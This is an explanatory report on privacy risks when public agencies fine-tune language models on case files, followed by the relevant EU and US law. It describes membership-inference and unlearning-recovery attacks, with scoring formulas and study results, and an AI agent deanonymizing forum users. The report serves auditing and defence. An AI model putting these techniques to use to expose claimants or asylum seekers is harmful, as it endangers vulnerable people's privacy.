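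Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answer. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made two models memorize the details of 400 invented people and then forget a few of them. After one method, a model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but auditors who could examine its internal probabilities recovered about 97% of the postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten.

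That figure counts correct characters and comes from only five people, so its exact value means little. But the same weakness appeared with other details. A method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" seemed to erase 82% of the information about years of birth, but only 3% was still missing after the audit. Another method resisted the audit better, though it had hidden less to begin with, and a wider search still found traces of the information. A model retrained without the details had nothing to recover.

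These auditors had full access to the model, which an ordinary user of a court's chatbot would not have, but simpler attempts can also succeed. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) showed that how well a model appears to have forgotten something varies considerably with the language of the question. A court that tested the removal of a record only in English might miss that the model still revealed it in Spanish. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could still recover information about the supposedly forgotten data.

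None of these experiments used sealed court records, but there is no obvious reason why such records would be easier to remove. Unlearning might be acceptable until the model is next retrained. If a court expects to seal many cases of a certain kind, such as those involving children, it would do better to leave them out of the training data.

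## Can a model reveal who was in the files, or infer what they leave out?

An attacker can sometimes work out that someone's record was in a model's training data without recovering any of its text. Researchers call this membership inference. In one experiment, a test identified 99% of a fine-tuned model's training texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of other texts. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, it identified 18%. Differential privacy can make such attacks little better than guessing, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

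Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that their file leaves out. It is harder to prevent because language models can often do it from general knowledge, without training on state files.

The experiments used news articles, emails, online posts and hospital records, so they are indirect evidence about benefit or asylum files.

### When membership is the secret

Finding out that someone's file was in the training data reveals little if a tax agency trained the model on every return in the country, since nearly every adult is in the data. But Rotterdam trained its welfare fraud model only on people it had investigated, so anyone who could show that a neighbour's file was in that data would know the city had investigated them. Asylum files are more dangerous still, because a government that persecutes its critics could learn which of them had asked for protection abroad,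 and might punish their relatives.

The earlier remedy of training only on people who were investigated can correct for uneven checks, but it also means that learning someone was in the training data reveals that they were investigated. Random audits help with both problems, because someone the agency picked at random was not necessarily under suspicion.

### How the test works

The basic test compares how well the fine-tuned model predicts a record with how well a model that never saw it does. For a record x, the score is

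s(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_reference(x)

The reference is often the original model from before fine-tuning. Subtracting its result corrects for text that any model predicts easily. A standard paragraph about the right to appeal, for example, gets a high probability whether or not it was in the training data. But if the fine-tuned model is much better than the original at predicting an odd sentence about a claimant's broken boiler and her brother's van, that sentence was probably in the fine-tuning data.

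A model trained on refusal letters also gets better at predicting refusal letters it has never seen, so improvement on a particular letter isn't enough to show that the letter was in the training data. In stronger attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the letter and some without. Suppose the loss per word averages 1.0 in the models trained on the letter and 1.4 in the others. If the agency's model has a loss of 1.05, the letter was probably in its training data.

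These tests require the text of the record and the model's probabilities for each word. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs the probabilities but not the record's text. It averages the score over other texts by the same person, and at times it worked almost perfectly. It works best on people who contributed a lot of data or whose writing is unusual. An asylum seeker who had told the same story to a journalist might be exposed this way, although officials write much of a case file, which probably weakens the signal.

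### A thousand suspects among 100,000 claimants

Suppose a hacker steals 100,000 benefit applications that don't show whom the agency suspected of fraud. The agency investigated 1,000 of the applicants and trained a model on their applications, so the hacker tests whether each application was in the training data. If the test correctly flags 60% of the investigated applicants and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it flags 600 people who were investigated and 19,800 who weren't, so only 2.9% of the flagged applicants were investigated.

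A second test catches only 20% of the investigated people but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. It flags 200 investigated people and 99 others, so a flag is right 67% of the time. This test misses most of its targets but is far more dangerous to the people it finds. Researchers therefore report how many members a test catches at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. (The first test can do harm too. If the hacker published its results, 19,800 people whom nobody had investigated would look like suspects.)

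Many studies also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over all false positive rates, so a test can have a low AUC and still be very reliable about a few people.

### Why fine-tuning reveals more than pre-training

Pre-training is a language model's first, long training on a huge collection of text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a strong attack could work at this stage, using more than 4,000 models trained on web text. Each attack typically used 128 reference models. When models made the usual single pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

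Attacks that need less compute do worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on pre-training data, and none clearly beat guessing. Some earlier results had looked better because of a flaw in the tests. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and ones from after 2023 as non-members. A simple classifier with no access to the model could tell the two sets apart, catching 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. An agency that tested its model by comparing old files with new ones would make the same mistake, because its forms and standard letters change over time.

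Fine-tuning usually involves much less data than pretraining and several passes through that data. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the attack's AUC against one model rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth. The attacker may also be able to download the original model and use it as the reference.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains where in a text to find the strongest evidence that a model was trained on it. If a model gives the correct word a probability p, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 18 times larger when p is 0.1 than when p is 0.95. Training therefore has the most effect on words that the model gets wrong, and only text in the training data gets this direct push. The paper's test looks only at words that the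 fine-tuned model still guesses wrong. It adds up the rises in these words' log probabilities since fine-tuning and divides the total by the sum of the falls.

They tried it on models fine-tuned on news articles. The last column applies their results to the example of the 1,000 investigated claimants.

| Model and training method | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Chance that a flag is right, at 0.1% |
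|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, all weights | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% | 30% |
| GPT-2, all weights | 82.6% | 33.1% | 77% |
| GPT-2, LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1% |

LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, helped a great deal here, but on a different collection of news, the test still caught 46.7% of members at 1% false positives with LoRA. Limiting training to a single pass through the data isn't reliable protection either, since the test caught 54.1% of members after one pass of training all the weights of a mid-sized model.

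An agency has to test for both extraction and membership inference, because even if testers can't extract any text from a model, an attacker may still be able to tell which texts it was trained on. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack most confidently labelled as training data, 713 were. Yet they estimated that extracting even the easiest of those would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that a leading membership test was barely better than guessing at predicting which phone numbers and email addresses they could extract.

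### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts an exact limit on any one record's influence. Let D be a dataset that includes a record, D′ the same dataset without it, and M the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The guarantee is that for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

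true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ near zero and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members on average. The guarantee also means that the attacker's odds of being right can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. In the example, the odds that a given claimant was investigated start at 1 to 99.

| ε | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | Most certain an attacker can become, starting from 1% |
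|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | Almost no limit | 60% |
| 8 | Almost no limit | 97% |

An agency that announces "differentially private" training without giving ε has therefore told the public very little.

At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise. Shrinking the changes without adding noise is not reliable. In one of Noor and colleagues' four models, it raised the share of details they could extract after 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

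Real attacks often succeed much less than the guarantee allows. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues' membership test performed about as well as guessing, and they extracted none of the emails and phone numbers they had planted, even those that appeared 50 times. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack that used a reference model trained on similar data. With ε = 8, this attack had an average AUC of 0.73 to 0.78, while a weaker attack had 0.51 to 0.55.

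The figures for the stronger attack may be too high. With ε = 0.1, its AUC still averaged 0.61 to 0.64, but the guarantee limits the average to about 0.525 if members and non-members are otherwise alike. Perhaps the two sets of texts differed in some other way, as in the Wikipedia benchmark, or there was an error in the training or the test.

### What private training costs

Noor and colleagues tested whether their models could tell if one sentence follows from another. There are three possible answers, so guessing is right about 33% of the time. Private training with ε = 5 reduced one model's accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% and another's from 86.5% to 73.8%. A third model's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

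An agency could probably do better than this, because the noise matters less when engineers average over more examples at each step, and Noor and colleagues used only 64. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used 4,096 and describes very large batches as essential for a useful model. Batches that large suit a national tax agency better than a town with a few thousand files.

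*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) found that private fine-tuning on medical text lowered GPT-2's accuracy on four sets of questions by 7.2% to 32.5%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A newer small model did better on all four sets without any fine-tuning than with either kind. An agency should therefore check that fine-tuning is worth doing before choosing the private method. Das and colleagues note that private training can also take up to 20 times as long.

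These were all small models. *DP-SelFT* (2026) also reports that private fine-tuning still often makes models substantially less useful, and proposes a way to reduce that loss.

A strong privacy guarantee probably reduces a model's accuracy most for people in unusual situations. If only three files describe a certain type of household, the model can't learn much from them. The guarantee also weakens the influence of a single wrongful refusal, which is welcome, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning Robodebt's income averaging, which appeared in hundreds of thousands of files.

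### Protecting a person with many documents

Most studies of private fine-tuning protect one document at a time, which gives less protection to a claimant whose file contains an application, several letters and an appeal. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, explain that if the guarantee for one document is ε, the guarantee for someone with k documents can be as weak as kε. With ε = 1 and 12 letters, the claimant's guarantee could be as weak as ε = 12, which would let the attacker in the example go from 1% to more than 99.9% certainty. More careful calculations give a lower ε, but the people with the longest files still get the least protection.

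Long files also give attackers more evidence. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) tested whether an attacker could tell which questions a model had been fine-tuned on, and got an AUC of 0.79 for single questions but 0.99 for sets of 20. Those questions didn't come from one person, but combining evidence should work the same way for 20 letters about one claimant.

Engineers can protect a person's privacy across all of their documents in two ways. They can combine the changes those documents make to the model, then limit the size of the combined change and add noise, or they can cap the number of documents per person and add enough noise to cover them all. Chua and colleagues tried both methods on a set of Enron emails in which half of the senders had written at most two emails and one had written 5,049.

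With a cap of ten emails per sender, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 19.5 without differential privacy to 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with the stricter ε = 1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The private models were clearly worse at predicting emails, though GPT-2 is old and very small.

This approach doesn't fully protect people who appear in someone else's case file. Chua and colleagues grouped emails by sender, which protects the sender but not the people the emails mention. Similarly, grouping benefit files by claimant wouldn't fully protect a man who appears in his former partner's file as well as his own. To protect him fully, the agency would have to find every file that mentions him.

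### Facts that the file leaves out

A benefit file might never name a man's illness but record a monthly hospital appointment and a drug that few people take. A language model with some medical knowledge can guess the illness from those details. Staab and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this kind of inference, using posts from online forums. They observed that the models mostly did what a skilled investigator could already do, but much more cheaply.

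Training on state files can add to this ability in two ways, by teaching the model patterns from other people's files and by including the person's own records. An agency can measure each effect by comparing three models. Suppose the original model, using general knowledge, correctly guesses an undisclosed illness for 60% of claimants. A model fine-tuned on other people's files gets 70%, and one also trained on these claimants' own files gets 73%. Patterns in the agency's files then add 10 percentage points, and the claimants' own records add 3. Differential privacy limits only the gain from the claimants' own records.

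*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made a similar comparison with older neural networks. In one test on Texas hospital records, attackers picked the 100 patients they were most confident were Hispanic.

| What the attacker has | With 5,000 similar records | With 50 similar records |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 62% right | 24% right |
| The model's answers | 60% right | 33% right |
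| The model's internal workings | 64% right | 50% right |

Attackers who already had plenty of similar data gained little from the model, but those with less learned a good deal about the population from it. Differentially private training didn't prevent this. Outsiders rarely have thousands of benefit or asylum files, so they are like the attackers with 50 records. An agency that releases its model's weights may reveal patterns that only its own staff could see before, which can also harm people whose files were never in the training data.

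A wrong inference can do harm too. If a model copied investigators' habit of wrongly inferring that claimants had undeclared partners, a caseworker might record its guess in a claimant's file.

### Putting names to redacted files

Language models can now combine such clues to work out who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

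The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent did less well on redacted interviews with scientists. It correctly named 9 of the 33 who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could verify. There is probably less public information about most welfare claimants than about either group, so a web search would find fewer of them.

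A second method may be more relevant to agencies, because it matches people across two collections of text without searching the web. A language model lists the identifying facts in each profile, a search finds the most similar profiles in the other collection, and a stronger model compares these candidates and answers only if it is confident enough. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Someone with a redacted benefit file and a housing register that includes names could try this too.

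None of this required fine-tuning on the people's records, so an agency that gives redacted files to contractors or publishes redacted judgments faces this risk even if it never trains a model. Fine-tuning might increase the risk by teaching a model local details, such as which hospital an acronym refers to, but Lermen and colleagues didn't test that.

An agency can try the attack on its own files before releasing them. At the prices in the study, testing 500 files would cost no more than $2,000. The agency should use the matching method on its own computers, because an agent that searches the web would send details from the files to outside companies.

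## What do the law and official audits require of such models?

In Europe, an agency needs a legal basis that covers training a model as well as running the programme, and many laws written before AI don't clearly provide one. American federal agencies are freer to train on their own records for their own programmes, and most of the legal disputes there are about sharing records between agencies. Both systems have rules on privacy and data quality, but neither has a rule about how fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on other tasks.

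The evidence here comes from laws, regulators' guidance and audit reports. Courts have said little about models trained on case files, so some of what follows is interpretation.

### Reusing files in Europe

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has a purpose limitation rule that bars an agency from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. To judge compatibility, the agency considers how closely the two purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has. It can skip this test if a law specifically permits the new purpose.

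The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which data were originally collected, provided there are safeguards. This helps researchers study whole populations, as they did with Dutch births, but not agencies that want to decide claims, because nobody is supposed to use statistical results to make decisions about individuals.

The agency also needs a legal basis. Companies can often rely on their "legitimate interests", but the GDPR doesn't let public authorities do this when carrying out their official tasks. According to DataGuidance, Norway's data protection authority thought legitimate interests might justify training a tool called LawAi on court decisions if identifying details were removed quickly and effectively. A benefits office would instead have to cite a law that gives it the task.

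### The Norwegian welfare agency's model

Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, runs a "sandbox" in which it advises organisations on real AI projects. Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) is the final report on one such project, by the welfare agency NAV.

By the time someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must have considered a meeting with them, their employer and whoever certified them as sick. The law requires this meeting unless it is clearly unnecessary, and NAV has to decide by week 17 whether to hold it. NAV suspected that many of these meetings wasted everyone's time, so it built a model to predict how long each person would stay off work. An adviser would see the prediction and make the decision.

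Datatilsynet examined the model's use and its training separately. Using the model means processing one person's details to decide about that person's meeting, a decision the law already requires NAV to make. Datatilsynet accepted that this use could be lawful.

Training the model required the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, sick-leave histories and free text from their sick notes. The law let NAV use information to decide whether a particular person needed a meeting. Datatilsynet doubted that the law was clear enough to permit something as intrusive as building a model from other people's medical details. It also concluded that NAV could lawfully use the model only if the training was lawful.

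These conclusions were guidance, and NAV remained responsible for its own legal assessment. The problem extends beyond sick leave, because laws permitting the use of personal information are rarely worded in a way that allows machine learning, according to *NAV*, Datatilsynet's English summary of the project. Datatilsynet recommends new legislation, partly because a public consultation would give such projects democratic backing.

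Datatilsynet also noticed a possible problem with having the model predict the length of an absence, which is only a proxy for whether a meeting would help. Some pregnant women, for example, may have long absences even though a meeting would clearly be pointless. A model that predicted their absences perfectly would still recommend meetings for them.

NAV hoped to eventually fully automate the decision whether to call someone to a meeting. The GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without real human involvement. Datatilsynet thought that calling someone to a meeting might have such an effect, because a person who fails to attend could lose their sick pay. It thought that not calling them probably wouldn't, as long as they had a real opportunity to request a meeting themselves. Keeping an adviser in the process doesn't automatically avoid the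 restriction, since a busy adviser might accept every prediction without thinking.

### When the model itself counts as personal data

An agency that deletes its training files but keeps the model may still hold personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's weights, even though nobody can read it there as they would a file.

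A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model or that the model's answers would reveal it, even by accident. The regulator has to consider all the means that the agency or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, including what those means cost and what other information the agency or others hold. A model designed to answer questions about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

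By this standard, the medical model that Furukawa and Oprea attacked would probably count as personal data, since fine-tuning doubled the share of people whose email address they could find. An agency that let only a few employees use its model would have a better argument that its model doesn't, because the EDPB says regulators can consider different levels of testing for internal and public models.

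The EDPB lists evidence an agency could offer, such as steps to remove personal data, use of differential privacy, and tests against extraction and membership inference. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that kind of attack. The EDPB doesn't set a maximum ε for differential privacy or an acceptable rate of successful attacks, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about the same model. An agency that can't document effective measures may break the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has extracted any data.

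If the model contains personal data, people may have the right to see, correct and sometimes erase their data, although erasing one person's data from a trained model is technically difficult.

The EDPB also considered what happens after unlawful training.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The same organisation uses a model that still contains personal data | The regulator decides case by case |
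| Another organisation uses such a model | It should have checked that the training was lawful |
| Someone has made the model truly anonymous | The unlawful training shouldn't affect later use |

The second row matters to agencies that buy a model from a contractor. The third row leaves a gap, because an anonymous model can still copy unfair decisions. If an agency removed every personal detail from a model trained on Robodebt files, the model could still treat average income as proof of a debt, and the GDPR would no longer apply to its weights. The GDPR would apply again when the agency ran a new claimant's file through the model.

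The opinion leaves out several of the questions agencies most need answered, including when a new purpose is compatible with the old one and how to handle sensitive data such as health records. It covers legitimate interests at length, but agencies usually can't rely on that legal basis.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses it calls high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of them.

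| Area | Counts as high-risk | Falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Assessing eligibility, or granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming a benefit | A chatbot that gives general information |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a person poses, or helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications | Checking travel documents |
| Justice | Helping a judge to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Anonymising judgments |
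| Tax | No category of its own | Most tools for administrative work, such as choosing audits |

A tool that only picks welfare recipients for investigation is harder to classify, because it doesn't reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act also exempts some preparatory tools, but never listed tools that profile people.

The Act doesn't count fixed rules written entirely by people as AI, so it probably wouldn't cover systems like Robodebt and MiDAS, but it would cover a language model fine-tuned on their decisions and used to assess claims.

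An agency that adapts a general-purpose model to decide benefit claims generally becomes its "provider" under the EU AI Act and takes on most of the duties. Article 10 requires the provider to document where the training data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how people labelled the data, and what the data are supposed to measure. The provider must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where the model's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Other articles require risk management, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*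 explains.

As of December 2026, these rules don't yet apply to the uses in the table, though they are demanding and address the right problems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act's original text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

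One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

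The amendments also help with a problem that NAV faced. To check whether its model discriminated, NAV might have needed sensitive details that the model didn't use, and Datatilsynet said this would require a new legal assessment. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias checks in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. One example it gives is biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits. The checks must be strictly necessary, and the permission doesn't help if the agency never recorded the details, as with race in American tax records.

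### American privacy and tax law

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs records that US federal agencies look up by a person's name or identifying number. An agency must publish a notice describing each set of these records. It can generally share them with its own staff who need them for their duties, but sharing them outside the agency requires the person's consent or an exception listed in the Act, such as a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. Training a model in-house to help run the same programme will often fit these rules.

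The Act also requires agencies to keep records used in decisions about people accurate, relevant and complete enough to be fair to them. This could help someone whose file contains a false fraud finding, but agencies can exempt some law enforcement records, as the IRS does with its audit files. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most visa applicants and asylum seekers have no rights under it. Another law extends some of the Act's rights to citizens of certain countries.

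It is unclear whether the Privacy Act covers a model's weights. Nobody looks up a person in the weights as they would in a database, but a user might type a name and get back a memorized address.

Section 6103 of the tax code is stricter. It makes tax returns and related information confidential, including whether the IRS is auditing someone. IRS staff can use this information for tax administration, which should cover training a model to select audits. According to Money, a GAO diagram shows an IRS tool that was trained on past audits and gives each return a risk score before a person reviews it. Other agencies can receive the information only under specific exceptions, and unlawful disclosure can be a crime.

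Section 6103 doesn't protect data that can't identify a taxpayer. If the IRS gave another agency a model trained on returns, the transfer's legality could therefore depend on whether anyone could recover taxpayers' details from the model. A test that tries to extract those details would then provide legal evidence as well as a technical check.

### Pooling records since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which directed federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. It also sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aim of finding waste and fraud is reasonable, since one agency may hold the wage or death record that shows another is paying someone by mistake.

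Opponents sued over several of the resulting projects. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. States challenged the Department of Agriculture's demand for records of people who receive food aid.

The clearest conflict with section 6103 arose from an April 2025 agreement between the IRS and the immigration agency ICE. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied around 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that the disclosure had probably broken the law and suspended the policy. Litigation continued in 2026.

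These disputes concern access to records more than training, but pooling the records would increase every risk of training. A model trained on tax, benefit and immigration files together could learn to treat an error in one as a warning sign in another, and a user cleared to see only one kind of file might get the model to reveal details from the others.

### What auditors found

The White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' AI in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, keep people accountable and offer a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover whether the data are of good quality and suit the purpose. The memorandum replaced a 2024 one that had more specific rules on finding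 and reducing discrimination.

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on how the IRS follows these rules, and found testing documents for only one of five AI uses. According to Bracken, the inspector general warned that without written procedures for checking data, the models' results could be inaccurate or biased. The IRS agreed to standardise and document its checks, and said it had already done so. It also promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using, about seven months after the memorandum's deadline for the required safeguards.

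Five uses are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but without documentation, an outsider can't tell a good check from a poor one. For a model trained on past audits, the documentation should at least record who chose the audits and whether later appeals changed the results.

An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted 126 AI uses active at the IRS in June 2025. The public list omitted 65 of them because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research. GAO also found that the IRS's own inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency short of people who could build and support AI tools.

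Britain's government has even less of an overview. In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track departments' use of AI models. Departments publish records of some tools, such as DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, but nobody can work out from these how many models the government has trained on case files.

### Which risks the rules reach

| Risk | Main rules that reach it | What they leave open |
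|---|---|---|
| Copying flawed decisions | AI Act rules on training data; M-25-21's data check | Nobody has to decide a sample of old cases again |
| Personal data held in the model | GDPR; perhaps the Privacy Act and section 6103 | No agreed level of safety; American law on weights is unsettled |
| Changed behaviour on other tasks | General duties to test and manage risks | No rule names it |

The first gap is serious because an unlawful decision can look accurate in a file. An agency that checked its Robodebt data in 2018 might have found complete records and correct arithmetic, but it would have needed a lawyer to ask whether averaging could prove a debt. The AI Act requires documentation of what the data are supposed to measure, which should prompt that question, but an agency convinced that it is acting lawfully could answer it wrongly.

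The third risk tends to go unregulated because the rules mostly apply to each use separately. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on refused claims and uses it both as a claims tool and in a helpline chat. The AI Act would require careful testing of the claims tool. For the chat, it might only require that people be told they are talking to a machine, so nobody would have to check whether the training had made the model more suspicious of them.

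The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't close this gap. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies such a model usually becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Colorado's training data had 46,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens and the training went through them three times, the total would be 69 million tokens, about 0.0005% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's original training. Yet fine-tuning on a few hundred examples has changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

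Regulators could fix this without a new law by asking any agency that fine-tunes a model to compare it with a matched control on every other task the agency plans to use it for.

### The case for flexibility and the case for limits

NAV wanted to train a model to help spare sick people and employers unnecessary meetings, but it may have needed a new law before it could do so. Meanwhile, advisers kept making the same decisions without it, with whatever biases they had. Datatilsynet acknowledges that people discriminate too, and that a model can measure unfairness that is now hidden in everyday work. Strict rules on training can therefore prevent a flawed system from being compared with a better one.

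Compliance also takes staff and money. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. The EU concedes that late standards made the burden heavier than expected. Staff shortages can also make models worse. According to FedScoop, IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits mean less training data.

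Critics who want tighter limits can reply that people have little choice about giving the state their records. A sick person who wants benefits must disclose a diagnosis, and a worker must file a tax return. If people fear that an agency will reuse their information against them, some will stop filing or claiming, which harms the programme and makes its data less representative. A biased model can also repeat one mistake across the country much faster than a biased adviser.

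The critics have the stronger argument on pooling records and on models that affect people's income or liberty. The agencies have a good case on research and testing, where a model can be useful without affecting anyone's claim. A law could allow an agency to train a model on its own files in a secure system, test it on past cases and publish the results, but require separate permission before the model influences a real decision.
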